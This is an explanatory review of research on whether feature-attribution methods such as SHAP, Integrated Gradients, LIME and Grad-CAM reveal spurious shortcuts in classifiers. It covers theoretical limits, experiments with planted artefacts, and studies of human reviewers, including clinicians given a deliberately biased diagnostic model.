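Suppressors can mislead a reviewer who understands the model's computation perfectly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise a doubt about whether attributions reveal that computation in the first place. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to

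*f(x) − E[f(X)]*

where *X* comes from the baseline, which can be a single example or a whole set of data. A linear method, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, gives each input the score its own function would receive alone. SHAP, the standard software version of Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME fall outside the theorem.

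The reviewer wants to know whether the model's output changes when one input moves by up to a distance *δ* from its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values more than *δ* away from it. Second, the range of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the present value with different straight-line segments further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

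Suppose the reviewer answers from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a model that responds to the input, and specificity is the probability of clearing one that does not, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

A reviewer who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would score 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit, hence the phrase "no better than random guessing". The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all models in the range, but it does not imply that attributions are wrong half the time on the models people train.

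Suppose a model's only input is the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.8, and the baseline is black, or 0. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's score at 0.8 minus its score at 0, regardless of the scores at brightness values in between.

| How the score varies with brightness | Attribution | Change in score from 0.80 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
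| Rises from 0 to 1 between 0.3 and 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily from 0, passing 1 at 0.8 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Falls steadily from 0 to −1 at 0.7, then climbs steeply, passing 0 at 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |

The watermark can have an attribution of 0 or 1 whether the model ignores small changes in it or responds to them. Adding separate functions of other inputs would not help distinguish these cases, because linearity keeps the watermark's score the same.

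This question concerns small or moderate changes, but a reviewer may care more about removing the watermark altogether. If removal means setting it to the baseline, the theorem's first assumption no longer holds, and the attributions in the table correctly give the effect of removal. When a model has several inputs, attributions may not give the effect of removing one of them. In the earlier example of min(*x₁*, *x₂*), Integrated Gradients attributed nothing to the second input, yet setting that input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

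The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time, mostly by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against using attribution to review images, because each input was a single pixel and a reviewer normally looks at a whole region, such as a tag or a side marker.

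### Testing a stated hypothesis directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then querying the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether an output responds to an input, a reviewer can try *n* random values near the present one and see whether any of them moves the output. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit of input, and the reviewer wants to detect effects of at least *ε*, this test never raises a false alarm about an input with no effect. It detects a real effect with a probability of at least

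*1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ*

With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five queries detect the effect of a single pixel with a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

A more specific hypothesis can take far fewer queries to test. When researchers pasted the copyright tag onto a picture of a sports car, or swapped the side markers between two X-rays, they needed only a few queries because they knew which change to make. The impossibility result does not apply to such a test, since the researchers observe the model's response instead of inferring it from an attribution. Attribution can still suggest what to test, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will suggest the right input.

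A direct test does not solve the suppressor problem. Changing *x₂* alone changes the output, so the test would correctly confirm that the model depends on *x₂*, and the reviewer could still wrongly reject the model. To tell a suppressor from a spurious input, the reviewer also needs to test whether the input is associated with the target in the data. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only inputs that both influence the model and are associated with the target.

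That filter would remove *x₂* and keep "Posting", but it would also keep legitimate predictors, so someone must still judge which associations will last. The filter can also discard inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose two inputs are independent coin tosses and the target is whether they match. Together the tosses determine the target, but neither is associated with it on its own. Wilming and colleagues studied only linear data, where this cannot happen, and they warn that solutions for linear data are unlikely to carry over to more complex settings.

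## Controlled experiments with planted faults

Theory shows what attributions cannot guarantee, but not how often they mislead someone reviewing an ordinary image classifier. To measure this, researchers plant a fault by adding a known artefact to the training images of one class. They confirm that the trained model relies on the artefact, then check whether the model's attributions reveal that reliance. Because they know the correct diagnosis, they can measure missed faults and false alarms, which nobody can do from case reports.

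### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The artefacts were a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blur applied only to the background. Each artefact appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, only images labelled "pre-puberty" had the tag, so a network could learn to predict that label from the tag.

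A network might still ignore the artefact, so the researchers measured each network's reliance on it with a spurious score:

*score = P( f(x with artefact) = j, given that f(x without artefact) ≠ j )*

Here *j* is the class that carried the artefact in training. To estimate the score, they took artefact-free images that the network assigned to another class, added the artefact, and counted how many predictions switched to *j*. They classed a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as clean only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. These cut-offs ensure that the two groups differ, but leave out networks that rely only partly on an artefact, whose faults may be harder to detect.

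The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals passing back through the network. They compared attribution maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

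To represent a reviewer who already suspects the artefact, they compared a faulty network's map for an image containing it with an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. High similarity means the method can confirm the suspicion. To represent a reviewer who does not know about the artefact, they compared the maps of a faulty and a clean network for the same image without the artefact. High similarity means the reviewer would notice nothing unusual. To measure false alarms, they compared the two networks' maps for an image with the artefact. High similarity means the clean network looks as suspicious as the faulty one. They also compared the clean network's map with the ideal map.

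The table gives the results for the tag. Each cell lists the hand X-rays, the knee X-rays and the dogs, in that order.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault: faulty network and ideal map | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Unknown fault: faulty and clean network, no tag | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |
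| False alarm: clean and faulty network, with tag | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
| False alarm: clean network and ideal map | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

In the first row, where the image contained the tag, the faulty networks' maps mostly had at least moderate similarity to the ideal map, and guided backpropagation did best. But the clean networks' maps often highlighted the tag too. For dogs, the gradient map was more similar to the ideal map for a clean network (0.76) than for a faulty one (0.71). A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted on such a map would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

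The similarity scores in the second row don't alone establish that the maps lacked any sign of the fault. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a reviewer to an unknown fault, but for three of the four methods the similarity is only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the faulty and clean networks' maps did differ. Their conclusion is still plausible, because two networks can produce different maps simply because their training started from different random values, and a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag. A reviewer would also rarely have a clean network for comparison.

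*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) reports a more basic problem with these measures. In a toy task of telling hearts from ovals, pure noise used in place of the attribution maps scored 0.965 on the known-fault measure, almost as high as the 1.000 scored by maps designed to be ideal. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated a similarity close to zero for two random images, so the high score for noise probably depends on how the software scales and compares the maps. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a useless method would score in the same set-up.

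### Faults that are hard to see

The blurred background gave much worse results. For a known fault, similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks, even though adding the blur switched more than 85% of the faulty networks' eligible predictions. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 for the blur. A reviewer who suspected the blur and checked an image containing it could still find no confirmation in the map.

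However, the size of this failure is uncertain. According to the main text, all methods struggled with blur, but an appendix table lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays. The label for these values is not defined in the paper, but it seems to refer to the same comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures whether a network responds to a concept that the reviewer defines with example images. It revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for those concepts. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not reliably distinguish faulty from clean networks. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. Its main weakness is that someone must think of the concept first. Another method proposes concepts automatically by dividing images into segments, but it isolated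 the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a decision, had a similar limitation. If the test image contained the artefact, a faulty network's most influential training images tended to contain it too, but the reviewer still had to think of choosing such a test image. A common quality check, the proportion of the most influential images that belong to the same class as the test image, could even mislead because it rose for faulty networks.

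Adebayo and colleagues say that other work partly supports these findings. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues also found attribution methods ineffective for artefacts that people can't see. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran similar experiments on text in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* and found that a method's success depended on the task, the planted fault and other properties of the dataset. A method that reliably finds a header word in newsgroup posts might therefore miss a different fault in another dataset.

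### The same watermark with and without a link to the class

The false alarms for the tag suggest that a map may highlight an artefact because it stands out visually, whether or not the network has learned to associate it with a class. Clark and colleagues tested this with three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded version, on half of each in the balanced version, and on none in the third. For each version, they trained five networks on each of five random splits.

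They measured performance by AUROC, another name for the AUC.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned to use the watermark, since they performed best when it tracked the class and their performance fell by 0.13 when it no longer did. The balanced networks performed about equally well on all three test sets. If attribution shows what a network has learned, the watermark should receive much more attribution in the confounded networks' maps than in the balanced networks' maps.

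To check this, Clark and colleagues added the watermark to every test image and calculated its relative importance:

*RIW = average attribution per watermark pixel / average attribution per pixel in the whole image*

The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or about 12%. An RIW of 1 means its share of the attribution equals its share of the pixels, and an RIW of 2 means it gets about 24% of the total attribution.

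The researchers used Integrated Gradients, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values with gradients, and Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. These are the averages for watermarked cats:

| Training images | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
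| Balanced | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermarks | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

Every method gave the watermark more attribution than its size would suggest, whatever the training data. The highest RIW values came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training, so ranking the three kinds of network by RIW would put the wrong one first. On the same cat images without the watermark, the average RIW for that part of the picture was close to 1 (0.99 to 1.24). A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced an RIW of 1.79 on the watermarked images.

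Clark and colleagues used *R*² to measure the share of the variation in RIW that each factor accounts for. Whether a test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced data accounted for only 2% to 3%. They conclude that attribution depends much more on visual prominence than on what the network has learned about the class.

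### How far the watermark result reaches

The 3% figure understates the difference between the networks on watermarked images, because it pools images with and without the watermark. The training data made little difference to the attributions when the watermark was absent, and most of the variation in the pool came from whether the watermark was present. For watermarked cats alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that confounded versus balanced training accounts for about 19% of the variation with LRP-αβ and about 11% with Integrated Gradients.

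Even so, a single map would be a poor guide to whether a network is confounded. A reviewer might flag every watermarked cat with an LRP-αβ score above 1.94, halfway between the confounded and balanced averages. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, this rule would flag about 70% of the confounded networks' maps and 33% of the balanced networks' maps.

Using absolute values may also hide evidence. Clark and colleagues calculated RIW from unsigned attributions, so support for "dog" and support for "cat" counted equally. The watermark should tend to count as evidence for "dog" in a confounded network but favor neither class in a balanced one. Suppose the attributions to four watermark pixels are all +1 in one network and +1, −1, +1 and −1 in another. Their absolute values are identical, but the signed totals are 4 and 0. A signed measure might therefore have separated the two kinds of network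 better. The result still applies to reviewers who look at unsigned maps, which are common for images.

The default settings predictably affect some of the methods. Integrated Gradients used its default black baseline, so a bright watermark tended to get a large attribution. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that the default baseline of zero meant white. The pictures showed the same content and the networks were about as accurate as before, but the watermark now lowered RIW for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε in all three versions of the data, and for Integrated Gradients in the confounded and balanced versions. It still raised RIW for Deconvolution and LRP-αβ. A reviewer could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same watermark because of how the software stores brightness.

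Clark and colleagues kept the default settings, arguing that people who review a real model do not know the right answer and so cannot tune a method until it finds the fault. This makes the experiment a realistic test of routine use, but other settings chosen in advance, such as a different baseline or LRP rule, might have revealed more. The researchers also used only one network design, with three convolutional layers.

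Some of the attribution to the watermark may have been faithful. The networks trained without watermarks lost accuracy when watermarks appeared in the test images, so the unfamiliar pixels influenced their predictions. The balanced networks might have used the watermark as a suppressor. The experiment shows that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that the network has learned to associate the watermark with a class, but it does not show that attributions are independent of the network.

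A second experiment tested lightness, a property of the whole picture. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar data but only 0.64 when lightness no longer tracked the class. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use it. Dark pictures were just as informative as bright ones in the confounded data, so reliance on lightness cannot explain this difference. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave more sensible results. Both kinds of altered picture raised the importance of lightness in confounded networks, and neither had a noticeable effect in the others.

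### What a comparison with other networks can reveal

Clark and colleagues found that a single map shows little about what a network has learned, but small differences can become clear over many maps. For watermarked cats and LRP-αβ, the averages for the confounded and balanced networks differ by 0.34, about as much as the values vary between images. Averaging over 100 images cuts that variation to a tenth. The difference would be obvious if the reviewer had a balanced network for comparison and if networks trained on the same data gave similar averages.

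Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information such comparisons could provide about a fault. They planted three kinds of artefact in two collections of computer-generated shapes: a small square, a vertical stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks. They then trained a second classifier to decide from an explanation whether the network was faulty, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

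The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier sees equal numbers of explanations from faulty and clean networks, its average loss in bits is

*loss = 1 − D + error*

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The last term reflects the second classifier's imperfection and would be 0 for a perfect classifier. Cardozo and colleagues found that trained classifiers were rarely close to perfect, so they reported accuracy instead. Accuracy also allows direct comparisons between attribution maps, influential examples and concepts, and it was about 0.5 for pure noise, as it should be.

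| Shapes and maps reviewed | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, all images | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, other classes, artefact absent | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 3D shapes, all images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3D shapes, other classes, artefact absent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients, rounded to two decimal places. The second and fourth rows are the most surprising, because those images neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class that carried it in training. The attribution maps for these images looked unremarkable to people, but the second classifier could still use them to distinguish faulty networks from clean ones, almost perfectly for the 3D shapes.

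This result does not necessarily contradict Adebayo and colleagues, because the reviewer has very different knowledge in the two experiments. The second classifier learned from 70 networks with the same fault, so it could learn how that fault changes a map. The fault was unknown only in that the researchers didn't specify where to look for it. A person reviewing one network has no such examples. The near-perfect scores could also reflect some other systematic difference between the faulty and clean networks, such as how the researchers trained them. The experiment shows that the maps can contain information about a fault, but not that a reviewer could extract that information for a new fault.

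### Testing a named suspect

A reviewer who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex, can check with three networks instead of hundreds. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called OSCAR, which compares the attribution maps of the network under review with those of two others. The second network is trained on the same task, but with data in which sex is unrelated to the label. The third is trained to predict sex. If the network under review relies on sex, its maps should resemble the third network's maps in ways that the second network's maps do not.

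OSCAR divides each image into regions, averages the attribution in each region, and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per network. The final step is a partial correlation between the ranking *T* of the network under review and the ranking *S* of the network that predicts sex, after removing what either shares with the balanced network's ranking *B*:

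*r(T, S given B) = [ r(T, S) − r(T, B) · r(S, B) ] / √[ (1 − r(T, B)²)(1 − r(S, B)²) ]*

Suppose *T* and *S* have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with *B*. The partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6, so most of the agreement between *T* and *S* remains after accounting for *B*. If *T* and *S* had a correlation of only 0.25, the partial correlation would be 0, because their shared similarity to *B* would fully explain their agreement.

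Achara and colleagues planted the fault by choosing which images to include, without altering any of them. In one training set of 10,000 chest X-rays, nearly all the women had fluid around the lungs and nearly all the men did not, or the reverse, with 25 exceptions in each direction. They created similar links between blond hair and gender in photographs of faces, and between Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

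A method that always raised an alarm would also produce high correlations, so the researchers gradually added training examples that broke the planted link. As the link weakened, the networks' accuracy on their worst group rose and the partial correlation fell, approaching zero for chest X-rays and becoming negative for faces. This dependence on the link's strength is better evidence for the method than high correlations alone.

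The researchers also tried to predict sex from the networks' internal states. For one network design on the chest X-rays, this worked almost as well when the network was trained on balanced data (AUC 0.91) as when it was trained with the strongest link (0.92). A network can therefore encode sex without relying on it much for the diagnosis, so a reviewer who tested only whether sex was encoded could raise a false alarm.

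Sex is hard for people to recognise in a brain scan, much as a blurred background may be hard to notice in an X-ray. With OSCAR, nobody has to recognise the fault on a map, because the third network supplies the pattern to look for. However, OSCAR needs images that line up with one another, labels for the suspect attribute and enough data to train a balanced network. It also compares only which regions the networks rank highly, and two networks could use different details within the same regions. Achara and colleagues therefore treat the correlation as evidence of a shortcut, not proof.

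*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) also compared networks trained with different links between a suspected spurious input and the label. Here the suspected input was the individual scanner. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into tissue and records the resulting sound. The researchers studied four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors. They corrected the visible traces for the two scanners used on patients, but a network could still identify which scanner had produced an image, with an AUROC of 1.0.

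They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, varying how strongly the scanner predicted the diagnosis. They measured this link with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that ranges from −1 to 1. With a coefficient of 0, the networks performed about equally well on both scanners. At −0.5, the networks did well only on test data with a similar or stronger link. When the link was as strong as possible, the networks based their predictions entirely on the scanner.

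The attribution maps, made with a method related to Grad-CAM, also changed. With no link, they mainly highlighted the centre of the image, where the researchers expected signs of disease. As the link grew stronger, they increasingly highlighted the area above the skin and the edges of the image, where the scanner's noise is most visible. At −1, they consistently highlighted an arc that matched a known noise pattern.

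These maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, whereas most of the variation in the watermark experiment did not. But unlike an ordinary reviewer, Bender and colleagues knew where the scanners left their traces and had networks trained without the link for comparison. Someone who saw only the final map might have mistaken the arc for anatomy. A map centred on the tissue would not have shown that a network ignored the scanner, because a network could still identify the scanner with an AUROC of 0.98 from a patch of just 3 × 3 millimetres, with measurements at several wavelengths.

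The favourable results all depended on knowledge or comparisons that a reviewer facing an unknown fault would lack. A reviewer who already suspects a visible tag can manage without the comparison, though the clean networks' maps show that the suspicion needs a further test. For a fault that people can't see, a comparison network can replace expert inspection, but its training data can't be balanced for an attribute that nobody has thought to record. Once someone has recorded the attribute, comparing accuracy between groups may reveal the fault without attribution, as it did for the scanners and for the faces and X-rays in OSCAR's tests. Attribution can then help to locate the input responsible.

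## Studies of people reviewing models with explanations

In most of the experiments with planted faults, software compared the attribution maps. In an ordinary review, a person looks at the maps and decides whether to trust the model. That person may overlook a fault even when the map shows it clearly, or reject a sound model because its map looks odd. Researchers have studied such reviews by giving people explanations of models whose faults the researchers already knew.

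### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Before recruiting anyone, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a reviewer. They added ten meaningless features to collections of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated reviewer read a few explanations, marked every meaningless feature in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. It did best when LIME produced the explanations and submodular pick selected the decisions to explain. The experiment did not test human judgement, because the simulated reviewer always recognised a meaningless feature.

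For their first test with people, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared the original newsgroup classifier with the cleaned one, which was less accurate on held-out posts but more accurate on web pages. Each participant saw up to six posts, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world.

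The test had four versions, with 100 participants each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by submodular pick. Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. Submodular pick improved their choices considerably, and LIME did better than the greedy method however the posts were chosen.

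No group made the choice without explanations, so the only benchmark is the 50% expected from guessing. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, in which participants looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing the data's serious problems. That suggests the explanations mattered, but the earlier study used a different task.

Choosing between two classifiers is also easier than reviewing one. A participant who distrusted both could still choose correctly by picking the one with the less suspicious list of words. A reviewer with a single classifier has to decide whether its reliance on a word such as "Posting" is reason enough to reject it.

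### The husky and the wolf

The second test used a single classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made faulty by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The reviewers were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent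 evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had identified snow or the background as a possible feature.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of this change might have occurred without the explanations. The students had already studied the same pictures, and they may have taken the repeated questions as a hint that they had missed something. A control group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

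The study also had no sound model, so it could not measure how often reviewers reject one. Of the 27 students, 17 distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, and 24 did afterwards. The same increase could occur if explanations made people more suspicious of every model. This matters because most models that reviewers see may be sound. If one model in ten were faulty, and reviewers rejected 89% of the faulty models (the rate in this study) and 30% of the sound ones, about three in four rejections would be mistakes.

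The increase in students who named snow is better evidence, because general suspicion would not lead them to the right cause. But at least one student named snow and still trusted the classifier, since three students trusted it and only two failed to name snow.

### A controlled repeat with uninformative maps

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the husky and wolf task with control groups. Participants studied some of the model's decisions and then predicted its output on new images, rather than saying whether they trusted the model. The researchers reasoned that someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output.

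Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk completed three rounds. In each, they studied five images with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on seven new images. One group saw no explanations, another saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out visually without using the model, and six other groups saw maps from different attribution methods. No group saw explanations during the tests, so participants had to apply what they had learned. The model was wrong about half of the images, so a participant who simply recognised wolves and huskies would predict its output no better than chance.

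The researchers ran the same experiment on two other tasks. In one, a model classified leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily distinguish by shape. In the other, a widely used image network classified kit foxes and red foxes, and half of the images shown were again ones it had misclassified. About 240 people took part in each task, roughly 30 per group. The table gives the percentage of the model's outputs that each group predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

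| Explanation shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
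| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly compared with no explanation. Each group had different participants, so the benefit cannot come from seeing the same pictures twice. Uninformative maps, made without the model, did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from having something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak, because scores with the uninformative maps were slightly lower on two tasks and slightly higher on the third.

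None of the methods helped on the foxes. Colin and colleagues used a common check, deleting the highlighted pixels, to test whether the maps were less faithful on this task. Faithfulness measured this way did not explain the result. On the other two tasks, the methods that scored best on this check were among the least useful to people.

The researchers favour the explanation that an attribution map shows which region of an image the model uses, but not which features of that region. If a map highlights an animal's ears, the model might be using their length, shape or colour. The researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, as they did for the foxes. The husky result also fits this explanation, because snow and grass look very different. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could also account for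 the pattern.

These participants only had to work out how the model decided. The experiment shows that a map can help people do that, but it does not show that they would then reject the model. Colin and colleagues also describe another study, with artificial images, in which participants had to identify the features that biased a model. Neither of the two kinds of explanation tested was better than no explanation. The study did not test attribution maps, but its result is another reason not to generalise from the snow example.

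### Reviewers with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues found in automated comparisons that clean networks' maps often highlighted a tag. They also asked 200 participants to assess a dog-breed classifier and rate how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models were sound and others relied on a planted artefact. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups that the model might rely on spurious signals.

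Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median recommendations.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

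Participants who saw neither a warning nor an explanation gave both models a median rating of 4, so the predictions alone did not expose the fault. With SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations, the median fell to 3 for the faulty model and stayed at 4 for the sound one. With influence functions, it fell to 3 for both. A test of only the faulty model would have made influence functions look as successful as the other two methods, even though they lowered the sound model's rating just as much.

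Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to definitively reject the faulty model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The results in the table are somewhat better for SmoothGrad and TCAV than that conclusion suggests, because both methods lowered the faulty model's ratings. Whether a drop from 4 to 3 would keep a faulty model out of use depends on how an organisation treats a neutral recommendation.

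TCAV was the only method that led warned participants to rate the faulty model below the middle of the scale, and the only one that significantly changed their ratings of that model. SmoothGrad's median ratings were the same with and without the warning. Participants may find it easier to connect a warning with a score for a named concept than with a bright patch on a map.

When participants saw no explanations, the warning lowered the sound model's median from 4 to 3 but left the faulty model's at 4. This is hard to explain, because a warning should do the opposite, and it suggests that some of the one-point differences in the table may be due to chance.

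Fifty-one participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The medians combine their results, so they don't show how well professionals would do as a separate group.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Clinicians usually use a model to help them make decisions about a patient rather than to evaluate the model. The Hospitalist describes a trial of this situation that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

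Clinicians assessed two patients without a model and then six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that contributed to each prediction.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density reflects age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving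 incorrectly.

Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased predictions (three diagnoses for each of three patients), so a fall of 11.3 points means about one extra error per clinician. The errors were mainly diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have.

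The heatmaps reduced the harm by about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would not have eliminated the harm.

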